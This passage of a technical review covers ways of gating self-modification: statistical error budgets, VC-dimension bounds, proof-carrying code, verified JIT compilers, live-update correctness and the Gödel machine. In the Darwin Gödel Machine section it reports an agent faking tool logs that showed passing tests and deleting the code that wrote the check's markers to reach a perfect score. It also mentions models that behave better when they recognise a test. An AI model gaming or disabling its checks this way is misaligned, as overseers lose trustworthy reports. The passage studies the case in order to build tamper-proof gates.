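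The experiment gives less support to the budget itself. A gate that ran the same confirmations at a flat 5% level, with no overall budget, also made no errors and needed slightly less testing. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also made no errors, and it reached the same success rate as the full method with less than a third of the comparisons.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 40-round sequences of changes whose true effects they knew. With separate 5% tests, between 3.35% and 3.95% of the sequences contained an error, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference. When the available improvements were small, the budgeted gate accepted about 0.3 of them per sequence, while the separate tests accepted 1.3. The budget therefore lost about three-quarters of the useful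 changes that the separate tests accepted.

The shrinking shares explain part of this loss. With at most 512 observations per confirmation, the test had a 28.7% chance of accepting one small improvement at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance by the tenth confirmation under the budget. Some of the weakness came from the particular test, but no test could have had more than a 14.6% chance with that much data and that share of the budget.

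Wu and colleagues also prove that the gate will almost surely stop accepting changes eventually if the evidence from any one confirmation has a fixed maximum strength and the shares of the budget add up to a finite total. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when this will happen. A builder may be able to keep the gate from stopping by collecting more data for later tests.

A third experiment used the gate on a real image classifier, trained on 100 categories from the ImageNet collection. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in a confirmation test with 25,000 random draws, and the gate accepted it. The second change had looked 0.43 points better during development, but in confirmation it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate kept the current model. The rejected model was 0.04 points better than the current one on a separate set of images,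 so the refusal reflects a lack of evidence for the change, not evidence of harm. A single sequence with two decisions also gives little information about the long-run error rate.

The revision also corrects a headline result from 2025. The first version reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, but that figure came from a different baseline comparison. Properly matched runs give a gain of 1.54 points. An error budget accounts for chance in sampling, but it doesn't protect against choosing the wrong comparison.

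### Reusing the same test data

Collecting new data for every confirmation can take a lot of resources, but reusing one set of test cases is risky. After many rounds, the changes that pass the gate tend to be ones that suit those particular cases. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when reuse is safe for systems that learn to make predictions. A later version of the paper is titled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

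They propose limiting in advance what the learner can become. They measure the flexibility of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "a job is urgent if its deadline is less than t hours away", for every value of t, have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single job as urgent or not urgent, but if two jobs have different deadlines, no rule can label the later one urgent and the earlier one not.

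If a family has VC dimension K and there are n test examples, then with high probability the measured error of every predictor in the family is close to its true error. The largest gap, ε, is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proposed rule, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin chosen in advance;
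- everything the changed learner could produce still belongs to a family fixed before anyone looked at the test data, with VC dimension at most K.

The term 2ε is there because the old predictor may be better than measured by up to ε, and the new one worse by the same amount. A change that passes this test therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. Since the bound holds for the whole family at once, the gate can use the same examples to test any number of changes without dividing an error budget among them. The margin also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

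Without a cap on the VC dimension of the full set of predictors the learner could come to use, no amount of data gives a guarantee that holds for every possible source of examples. In the numerical experiments of the 2025 version, a Two-Gate learner accepted a few early changes and then levelled off. Learners without the cap kept changing their family of predictors, and their performance on new data got worse.

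The guarantee makes the test very hard to pass. If the constant in the formula is 1, a family with K = 100 and 10,000 test examples gives an ε of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a change would pass only if it cut the measured error by more than 20 points. Reducing that requirement to about one point would take about 4 million examples, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often perform much better than these worst-case bounds predict. The theory also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is doubtful for an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next.

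### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known working example of a self-modifying system that relies on tests instead of formal guarantees. The system started as a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own code, but the language model that powers it stays the same.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten coding tasks, and 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the most promising agents attempt another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than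 its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in its test set, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage. A version that kept no archive and always modified its latest agent did worse.

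The Polyglot experiment also shows why a gate needs fresh test data. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier for it. If an agent can solve 31% of tasks, its score on a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the highest scorer among many agents is likely to have been lucky. Much of the gain was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, even though the system had not used Polyglot to select it.

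Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a separate run in which the language model, when given long inputs, sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never called. In one example, the agent wrote a fake log in which every unit test passed. The log became part of its input, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its model from faking tool calls. The agent's code added markers to the log at each real tool call, and a separate check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a call. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and only agents that showed no faked calls could score above 1. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through genuine improvements, such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications by removing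 the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then found nothing, and the model could go on faking tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's complete record of code changes, which showed the researchers what the agent had removed.

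### Keeping the gate out of reach

The agent with the perfect score got it by deleting the lines that wrote the markers used as evidence for scoring. It could do this without changing the code that calculated the score, because those lines were part of its own program. If the software that carried out the tool calls had kept the record instead, deleting the lines would not have affected the score.

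The same reasoning applies to any gate that tests. Its guarantee that an accepted candidate did well on a particular test assumes that this test is the one that ran. If a candidate can alter the test cases, the scoring code, the clock, the record of its own behaviour or the tally of the error budget, it can get a high score without performing well. Running more tests doesn't help, because the altered test gives the same good result every time. This problem doesn't arise in Theorem 3, because the gate simulates each candidate and a simulated program cannot affect the simulator. Real systems have to create that separation, for example by running candidates in an isolated environment where they cannot write to the gate's files. Even in isolation, a candidate may recognise a test and behave better during it, as some language models can.

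The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and its method of choosing parents outside the agents' control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. This need not weaken a gate, because the gate tests a candidate's results regardless of how the candidate was produced. Letting agents edit the scoring or the acceptance rule, however, could weaken it.

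Other designs change when and how the testing happens. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This suits cases like the SWE-bench run, where some weaker agents led to better ones. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, rewrites its own tools while working on a task. That leaves little opportunity to run a benchmark before a change takes effect, so safety depends more on limiting what the agent can do.

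A gate that nobody can change is the simplest to protect, but it prevents the system from ever improving its own tests. Wang and colleagues would allow a change to the gate only if it preserves the cap on what the learner can become. Something must then check that each change preserves the cap, and that check also needs protection. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

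## Proving properties of code that rewrites itself

Proofs can cover cases that tests miss, but the standard methods for proving things about programs assume that a program's code doesn't change while it runs. A self-modifying system breaks that assumption whenever it writes new code into the memory it is running from.

### Hoare logic

The computer scientist Tony Hoare published the best known of these methods in 1969. A statement in Hoare logic has three parts, written {P} C {Q}. The precondition P describes the variables before the program C runs, and the postcondition Q describes them afterwards. The statement is true if, whenever C starts with P true and finishes, Q is true at the end. For example:

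```
{x ≥ 0}
x := x + 1
y := 2 × x
{y ≥ 2}
```

The proof works backwards. For y ≥ 2 to hold after the second line, 2x ≥ 2 must hold before it, so x ≥ 1. For x ≥ 1 to hold after the first line, x + 1 ≥ 1 must hold before it, which simplifies to the precondition, x ≥ 0.

By this definition, a program that never finishes satisfies every postcondition. Logicians call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish.

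P and Q do not describe the program C itself. The proof assumes that the machine will run the second line as written, whatever the first line does. On a real computer, however, both lines are bytes in the same memory as x and y, so an instruction that writes to memory can change the instruction after it. Jensen, Benton and Kennedy (2013), in *High-level separation logic for low-level code*, say that the usual three-part statement does not apply directly to machine code because code and data are mixed in this way and because machine-code programs often never finish.

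### A program that overwrites its own first instruction

Suppose a program has three instructions, stored at addresses 1, 2 and 3, and a variable r that starts at 0:

1. Add 1 to r.
2. Write the instruction "stop" into address 1.
3. Jump to address 1.

The program adds 1 to r, replaces its first instruction, jumps back and stops, so r ends at 1. Anyone who assumed the code was fixed would mistake this for an endless loop. Since an endless loop satisfies every postcondition, they could "prove" that the program ends with r = 100.

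In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg adapted Hoare logic to self-modifying code by treating code as data, so that a precondition can require address 1 to contain "stop" just as it can require r to be 1. They divide a program into blocks, and each block's precondition includes the instructions that must be in memory when the block starts. Several blocks can share an address. Myreen (2010) explains in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* that any of these blocks may be present or absent, but one must be present whenever the program starts running at that address. The proof shows, for each block, that if it starts with its precondition true, it leads to a state that satisfies the precondition of some block at the address where execution continues.

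The small program needs two blocks, both at address 1:

- Block A requires the three original instructions to be in memory and r to be 0.
- Block B requires "stop" to be at address 1 and r to be 1.

The program starts in block A. The first instruction sets r to 1, the second puts "stop" at address 1, and the third jumps there. Block A's precondition is now false, but block B's is true, and block B stops immediately with r = 1. The false claim that r ends at 100 no longer has a proof.

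A program might also write a different instruction each time it loops. One block can still cover all the versions if they have a common form, such as "add n to r" for any whole number n. But whoever writes the proof must know what form the new instructions can take.

Separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic, has a frame rule under which a valid proof about one part of memory stays valid when we add any fact about a separate part. This saves us from stating in every proof that the rest of memory stays the same. Cai and colleagues showed that the rule still works when some of that memory holds code. They checked their logic in the proof assistant Coq and applied it to small MIPS and 16-bit x86 programs, some of which generated code as they ran. They proved only partial correctness.

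### Stale instructions

Cai and colleagues also left out the instruction cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps copies of instructions. When a program overwrites an instruction in main memory, the cache may still hold the old one. In the example above, the jump back to address 1 could then run "add 1 to r" again, and r could end at 2 or more, even though the proof would be valid for a machine without a cache.

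Myreen included the cache in a proof about just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it is running. In Myreen's model of an x86 processor, writes go to main memory, but the processor looks for instructions in the cache first. Before each instruction, the cache may reload or drop any of its entries, and the proof has to hold in every case.

In this model, code is data that is safe to execute, meaning that the cache has either no copy of it or an accurate one. Overwriting an instruction turns it back into ordinary data. To make it safe again, the program must clear the cache by jumping to an address held in a register. Intel's manual was ambiguous about which jumps clear the cache, so Myreen assumed this effect for only one kind.

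Myreen verified two compilers for a language with eight instructions, such as "push" and "subtract". The first translates the whole program before running it. The second translates each part only when the program reaches it, and it modifies its own output. Wherever the program can branch, the generated code initially calls the code generator. When that call runs, the generator translates the missing part and overwrites the five-byte call with a five-byte jump to the translation.

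The generated code depends on which branches the program takes and in what order. The proof only has to show that each patch point always contains either the original call or a jump to a correct translation, so it doesn't have to list every possible result.

Myreen proved total correctness, meaning that if a program in the input language stops and there is enough memory, the compiled version also stops and gives the right result. The work took about 4,500 new lines of proof scripts and reused about 8,200 from earlier projects. Code produced by the first compiler found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.13 seconds, about the same as an optimised C program. The guarantee depends on the processor model, which Myreen and colleagues had tested extensively against real hardware, and on a small unverified C program that requests memory and starts the compiler.

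### A JavaScript engine that never patches its code

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a verified engine for a subset of JavaScript. Its compiler speculates about the types of data a program will use. If an addition has so far received only whole numbers, the compiler produces fast code for whole numbers, along with a check called a guard. If the guard later detects another type, the engine returns to a slower interpreter. Mistakes here are dangerous because a browser runs code from any website, and a missing guard can let an attacker corrupt the browser's memory.

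The main theorem is that the engine's RISC-V and x86-64 executables never crash, whatever JavaScript program they run. A crash here includes running an illegal instruction or using memory without permission. On RISC-V, it also includes running code that the engine has changed since it last cleared the instruction cache.

The user chooses the JavaScript program, so nobody knows in advance what machine code the engine will generate. The proof therefore has two stages. The first shows that a model of the compiler, written in the proof assistant Lean, produces safe code for every well-formed function and every record of the types seen so far. The second shows that the compiler inside the executable generates exactly the same code as the model.

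Unlike Myreen's second compiler, Ebner's engine never patches its code. It writes new code to a fresh area of memory, then makes that area executable and permanently read-only. If a guard fails, the engine abandons the old code and may later compile a new version elsewhere. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover instructions that change. The drawback is that the engine never frees the memory used by old code, but it compiles each function only a limited number of times, so it wastes little memory.

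The first version of the proof was valid, but part of its trusted base was wrong. Its model of the RISC-V machine had no instruction cache, the same gap as in the work of Cai and colleagues. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it pointed out the omission. Once the machine model included the cache, the proof failed. The engine had been asking the operating system to clear the cache without checking whether the request succeeded, so it could have run stale code. It now discards the new code if the request fails.

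AI agents wrote almost all of the engine and its proofs in four weeks, with about 180 prompts from one researcher. The proofs contain about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines of proof per line of C. Ebner considers that ratio too much work for people but feasible for agents. In tests on an emulator, the RISC-V version ran 2 to 25 times faster with generated code than with its own interpreter.

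The theorem guarantees only that the engine never crashes, not that it computes the right answers. The engine also has no optimising compiler, which is where most compiler bugs in production browsers occur. Ebner notes that another project, CoreJIT, includes a proof that a speculating compiler preserves the meaning of programs, but the proof assumes that the final step, which turns assembly code into bytes in memory, is correct.

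### Programs not designed for proof

Both compilers were easier to verify because their authors designed them for verification. An update gate may instead receive a finished binary, a program in machine code.

Automatic analysers usually start from a map of which instructions can follow which, but a program that can rewrite itself has no fixed map. Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie (2014), in *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, built an analyser that works without one. It uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a set of possible values for each piece of data. If the data is an instruction, the set contains the instructions that might run next. In the three-instruction program, for example, such an analyser could record that address 1 may hold "add 1 to r" or "stop", and follow both.

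Blazy and colleagues proved in Coq that the analyser is correct, and ran it on several of the programs from the 2007 work. The analyser finds memory safety properties automatically, so most of the human effort goes into one proof about the analyser instead of a new proof for each program. Rice's theorem implies that no such tool can settle every case. If the analyser can't narrow down what a program might write over its own instructions, it has to allow for almost any instruction running next and can establish very little.

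Proving a property by hand takes more work but can establish more. *Source-free, Machine-checked Validation of Native Code in Coq* (Hamlen, Fisher and Lundquist, 2019) presents Picinæ, a system for proving properties of binaries, whose trusted definitions take up only about 200 lines. Because x86 instructions vary in length, a jump into the middle of one can run a different instruction, so Picinæ decodes an instruction at every address where one could start. A proof of total correctness for a 24-instruction routine that measures the length of a text string took about 230 lines, over half of them about binary arithmetic.

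*Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends Picinæ to programs that change only part of an instruction, such as the number it adds. The work appeared in the student research competition at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in June 2026. It gives a detailed proof about a toy program but only sketches how to verify a realistic hot patcher, a tool that changes a program without stopping it.

### Updating a program without losing its data

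Hot patching adds another difficulty, because the new code inherits the old version's data. Suppose the old scheduler stores the time left before each deadline in minutes, and the new one stores it in seconds. Each version may have been proved correct, but if the update copies the numbers unchanged, the new scheduler will treat a job due in 120 minutes as due in 120 seconds.

A live update needs a state mapping. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (Shen and Bazzi, 2015) defines this as a function that takes the old version's internal data and current position in the program, and returns data and a position for the new version. The mapping can't change messages the program has already sent.

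For the scheduler, the correctness condition is a statement in Hoare logic. The precondition is that the old list is valid. The program is the mapping, which multiplies each number by 60. The postcondition is that the new list is valid and contains the same jobs with the same real deadlines. The statement must hold at every point where the update can happen. During a sort, for instance, a job may be in a temporary variable instead of the list, and a mapping that copies only the list would lose it.

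Many live-update systems avoid some of these problems by refusing to change any function that has started but not finished. Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues (2009) evaluated this rule in *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*. The rule would make the scheduler wait until the sort is over, but it wouldn't catch the confusion between minutes and seconds.

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, defined an update as valid if the program must eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached had it been running from the start. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether an update is valid in every case.

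Suppose the mapping sets a flag that the new version never sets in normal operation. When the flag is set, the new version runs an arbitrary program x, then clears the flag and all of x's data and starts normally. The update is valid exactly when x stops, so no general test for validity can exist, because it would solve the halting problem. Gupta and colleagues also gave conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language, where programs consist of procedures that call each other. The simplest way to meet the definition is for the mapping to produce a suitable state immediately, as the scheduler's mapping does when it multiplies by 60.

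An update can be valid in this sense and still be bad. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from each computer. An update that disconnected every user would count as valid, while a sensible one that left existing connections alone might not, because a computer already over the limit could keep its connections open and prevent the server from ever reaching a state that the new version allows.

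They therefore ask programmers to state what users should be able to rely on. For a database, one requirement might be that a user who stores a value can still retrieve it after an update, provided nobody has changed it. Their tool combines the old version, the new version and the mapping into one program that can switch versions at any permitted point. Ordinary verification tools can then analyse it as if it were a program that never changes.

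Hayden and colleagues tested this method on updates to six releases of Redis, a widely used database, and on some smaller programs. A tool that explores possible runs, but may miss some, could analyse all the programs, often in less than a minute. A stricter verification tool proved properties of many of the smaller programs. Both tools found faulty mappings, and checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version. The method covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and the checks left out Redis's networking code.

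Bug fixes are difficult to handle because the new version is supposed to behave differently. Shen and Bazzi point out that if the old version has already produced a wrong output, no mapping can make the whole run correct. They identified several kinds of change that keep a program compatible with its existing users, such as clearer messages and new options. These kinds made up an average of 32% of the changes they studied in real programs.

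Work on hot patching in safety-critical products still relies heavily on restricting the code. *Patchlings* (2026) describes a system for car controllers that gives each function a single entry and a single exit, and forbids recursion. It also chooses when to apply a patch so that the controller's tasks still meet their deadlines. These rules reduce the checking engineers have to do after a patch, but don't eliminate it.

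### Which changes a proof can cover in advance

Self-modification is easiest to verify when a fixed generator produces all the new code, because one proof about the generator then covers all its output, as in the work of Myreen and Ebner. Verifying patches to existing code is also manageable if we can specify in the proof where each patch goes and what forms it can take. A live update needs a new mapping and a new proof for each version, but both can be simple if the program updates only when idle.

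Programs are much harder to verify when one thread rewrites code while another runs it. Ebner's engine has a single thread, and the 2019 version of Picinæ didn't cover processors with several cores working at once.

If the generator is replaced, the old proof doesn't apply to the new one. The fixed-generator approach doesn't work for the Darwin Gödel Machine either, even though its language model never changes. The model can write almost any program, including unsafe ones, so no proof can show that everything it writes will be safe, and each rewrite needs its own proof.

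## Accepting only changes that come with a proof

If every rewrite needs its own proof, someone has to find it. A gate can leave this work to the proposer and only check the proof, so the proposer can be untrusted or even unidentified.

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Some applications run faster if the kernel runs a piece of their code, but a mistake in that code could crash the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, George Necula and Peter Lee (1996) described a check they had built that accepts such code only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. They called this method proof-carrying code.

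### Proof-carrying code

The method has three steps:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the safety predicate. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the rules. The policy also lists the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, and gives a precondition, which is what the kernel promises will be true when it calls the program.
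2. The author writes a program, runs the procedure to get the formula, proves it and attaches the proof.
3. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it. If so, the kernel runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

The kernel recomputes the formula in case someone has altered the code. A change to the code usually changes the formula, and then the old proof no longer matches. If the altered code has a valid proof, it still obeys the policy, so the kernel can run it safely.

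In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user's process. A user may install code that reads both, but the code may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel puts the tag's address in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes after the tag. The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are safe to read, and that r0 + 8 is safe to write if the tag isn't zero.

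Suppose the user's program adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. The procedure works backwards through the instructions, as in Hoare logic. Each read adds the condition that its address is readable, and each write adds the condition that its address is writable. For this program, the formula requires the following to hold whenever the precondition does:

- r0 + 8 is readable;
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable;
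- if the number at r0 + 8 − 8 isn't zero, r0 + 8 is writable.

The expression r0 + 8 − 8 appears because the program computes the tag's address from the data word's address. The proof has to show that it equals r0. In 64-bit arithmetic, this requires a separate rule that applies only if r0 holds a valid register value, so the precondition includes that condition too. The kernel checked the whole proof in 1.4 milliseconds, using a checker about five pages of C code long.

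### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, and to write only to the working memory. A filter could jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

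| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. When the theorem prover needed no help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than checking the proof took.

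The usual method at the time was to interpret each filter and test every memory access as it happened. Interpreted filters ran about ten times slower than filters with proofs. Another method inserts checking instructions into the code, and the filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than those filters. For the TCP filter, the faster running speed made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. Necula and Lee counted 1,000 packets a second on their network, so this would take about 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

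These filters were favourable cases for finding proofs because none of them had a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of each pass through the loop, and finding a good one can be difficult. Even without loops, the prover sometimes could not finish a proof until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic. Necula and Lee regarded automating proof-finding as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

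### Two writes to an 800-byte buffer

Linux has a modern counterpart to these filters called eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel. The eBPF verifier examines each program first. It normally receives no proof, so it must quickly construct its own argument that the program is safe. To save time, it records a range of possible values for each number and ignores most relations between numbers.

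*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two lists of active function calls, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first write can use the whole buffer and returns n, the number of bytes it wrote. If n is negative, which signals an error, the program stops. The second write starts at byte n and can use at most 800 − n bytes, so it cannot go past the end of the buffer.

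The verifier calculates that n is between 0 and 800 and, separately, that 800 − n is also between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges to get an end point between 0 and 1,600, and rejects the program because 1,600 is past the end of the buffer. The write could reach byte 1,600 only if n were 800 where the write starts and 0 where the program calculates the write's length. This is impossible because both places use the same n, but the ranges don't record that.

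A proof can restore this relation. Let t be the byte where the second write may end. The verifier states the danger as a formula, "n is between 0 and 800, and t is greater than 800". If no value of n makes this true, the write is safe. The proof assumes the formula and derives a contradiction in 33 steps, numbered from 0:

- Steps 3 to 22 show that the write starts at byte n. This takes 20 steps because the machine extends n from 32 bits to 64, adds it to zero and cuts the result back to 32 bits.
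- The next two steps combine this with the fact that n + (800 − n) = 800, which the proof established at the start, and conclude that t = 800.
- Steps 25 to 29 show that t is therefore not greater than 800.
- Step 30 assumes the formula, step 31 takes from it the claim that t is greater than 800, and step 32 derives the contradiction.

The whole proof takes up 852 bytes. It never uses the range of n, which was the only thing the verifier knew about it.

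### The eBPF Certificate Framework

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented at the operating systems conference SOSP in 2025, obtains such proofs automatically. It keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. The kernel then pauses the analysis, traces back through the instructions that led to the problem and records exactly what they compute. From this it builds a formula like the one above, which it sends out of the kernel to cvc5, an automatic theorem prover. If cvc5 finds a proof, the kernel checks it and resumes the analysis.

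Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed the framework to the Linux developers that November. The kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, while provers of this kind have more than 500,000. Each of the checker's 50 rules works independently, so a developer can understand or add one without studying the rest. The checker reads a proof once from start to finish.

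Even a simple fact can need a long proof. In Sun's example, a program shifts a signed 32-bit number right by 31 places, which leaves 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of that result and −134, which gives 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the result is −136, so it can never run. The verifier's approximations still allowed −136, so it examined the branch and rejected the program because of an error there. The proof that the branch is unreachable has 715 steps and takes 17,244 bytes.

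With the framework, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. Sun told a kernel maintainer that the 512 programs came from 1,588 compiled files, many of which were the same source code compiled with different settings. Sun removed files that led the verifier through the same analysis, but many of the remaining programs had still been rejected for similar reasons. The 79% is therefore good evidence about the kinds of rejection that compiler settings produce, but weaker evidence about eBPF programs in general.

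The proposal, a request for comments, would have made the framework available only to privileged users. The maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, replied with questions and wrote, "This is not a review yet." Three months later, the public thread still contained no fuller review. A related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, is closer to the 1996 design because the compiler finds the proofs in advance and ships them with the program. Both approaches depend on a correct checker to keep the kernel safe, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while building Keel, a verified replacement.

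### The Gödel machine

Necula and Lee's gate protects a kernel from other people's code. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar gate for a system's changes to itself. His Gödel machine acts in an environment and tries to maximize its expected future reward, or utility. While one part of its program acts, another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

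The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, how the environment behaves, possibly in terms of probabilities, and how to calculate utility. They also include the ordinary rules of logic and arithmetic, and the machine's complete initial program, which lets the machine prove theorems about its own code.

The proof searcher runs many short programs that try to derive theorems and can also propose a replacement for any part of the machine's code. The search ends when a program proves that switching to its proposed replacement now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The machine then switches immediately.

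The theorem must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which includes any better replacement the search would find later. If the machine compared the replacement only with its current program, it might accept a small improvement that got in the way of a much larger one. Because the comparison includes later replacements, Schmidhuber called the switch globally optimal, although this holds only if the axioms are true.

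Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in this way on a realistic task. One reason is that the theorem it must prove is much broader than a theorem about one component, such as a sorting routine. It covers everything the machine would do after the switch and everything it would do if it didn't switch, including what its own search would discover. Another reason is that the proof needs axioms describing the environment. Few people could write these down for a game of chess against a particular opponent, and nobody can do it for an office or a city.

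The search is also very slow. In one version, an n-bit program gets 2⁻ⁿ of the search time, so short programs run first. If the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 100 bits long and needs one second to run, the search takes about 10³⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years. A hundred bits is less than 13 bytes. The proof about the 800-byte buffer is 852 bytes long, although a program that produces it could be shorter.

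The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead of proofs because its designers considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. A Gödel machine switching to a stronger logic would also face the same obstacle from Löb's theorem that the scheduler faced with its new proof checker.

### Improvements that no proof gate accepts

A faster search would find more proofs, but some improvements have no proof. Moser and colleagues call the Gödel machine the standard example of a gate that requires proofs, and show that every such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

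The first list contains every update that the gate could accept. An update is a pair (p, q), where p is the current program and q is its replacement. A program can produce this list by running the proof checker on every combination of p, q and certificate, from shortest to longest, and printing the pair whenever the certificate passes. Every update with a certificate that passes eventually appears.

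The second list would contain every real improvement, and no program can produce it. Take the score from earlier, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let q be a program that scores 1. Replacing p with q is then an improvement exactly when p scores 0. For any program x, we can write a program p that runs x and outputs 1 if x stops. If x never stops, p scores 0, so (p, q) is an improvement and would eventually appear on the second list. We could therefore find out whether any program x stops by running it until it stops or (p, q) appears on the list, which would solve the halting problem.

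A program can list every update the gate accepts, but no program can list every improvement, so the two lists must differ. If the gate is sound, every update it accepts is an improvement, so it must miss some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the program that lists the accepted updates, and that program would then list every improvement. Adding axioms lets the gate accept more updates, but the same argument applies to the new gate.

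With this score, the missing proofs are about the old program. Running q confirms that it outputs 1, but there may be no proof that p never does. For a property like "never deletes a user's file", the missing proofs are about the new program, and a similar argument shows that infinitely many safe programs have no safety proof the gate would accept.

We can often enforce a property like this even when we can't prove that a program has it. Suppose q is safe but has no proof. We can wrap q in a few lines of code that block every attempt to delete a user's file. The wrapped program does the same as q, because q never attempts this, and now only the wrapper needs a proof. Necula and Lee mention a similar option for their kernel. A programmer who can't prove that a memory access is safe can add a run-time check, which makes the proof easier but the program slower. The Gödel machine can't use this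 method, because no wrapper can block a program at the moment it turns out to be worse than the old one.

### When AI writes the proofs

For many useful updates a proof exists, and the main obstacle has been the work of writing it. AI has made proofs much easier to write. In the clearest example from 2026, AI agents produced an average of about 17,000 lines of proof a day for Ebner's JavaScript engine.

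A gate that requires proofs can use proofs written by an AI without anyone having to trust the AI. If a model produces a hundred faulty proofs and one valid one, the only loss is the time spent checking them.

Progress on existing software is less even. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes writing large proofs about such software as still "highly manual", and presents a system that uses language models to automate the search for proofs. Ebner's agents had the advantage of writing the engine and its proofs together, and proposers who submit changes through an update gate can be asked to do the same.

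Proofs that take little work to produce help most when the property is easy to state, such as "never crashes" or "keeps every job". They help the Gödel machine much less, because even an excellent prover can't show that a rewrite will raise future reward in the real world unless someone first supplies true axioms about that world.

### Agents that cannot rewrite their checker

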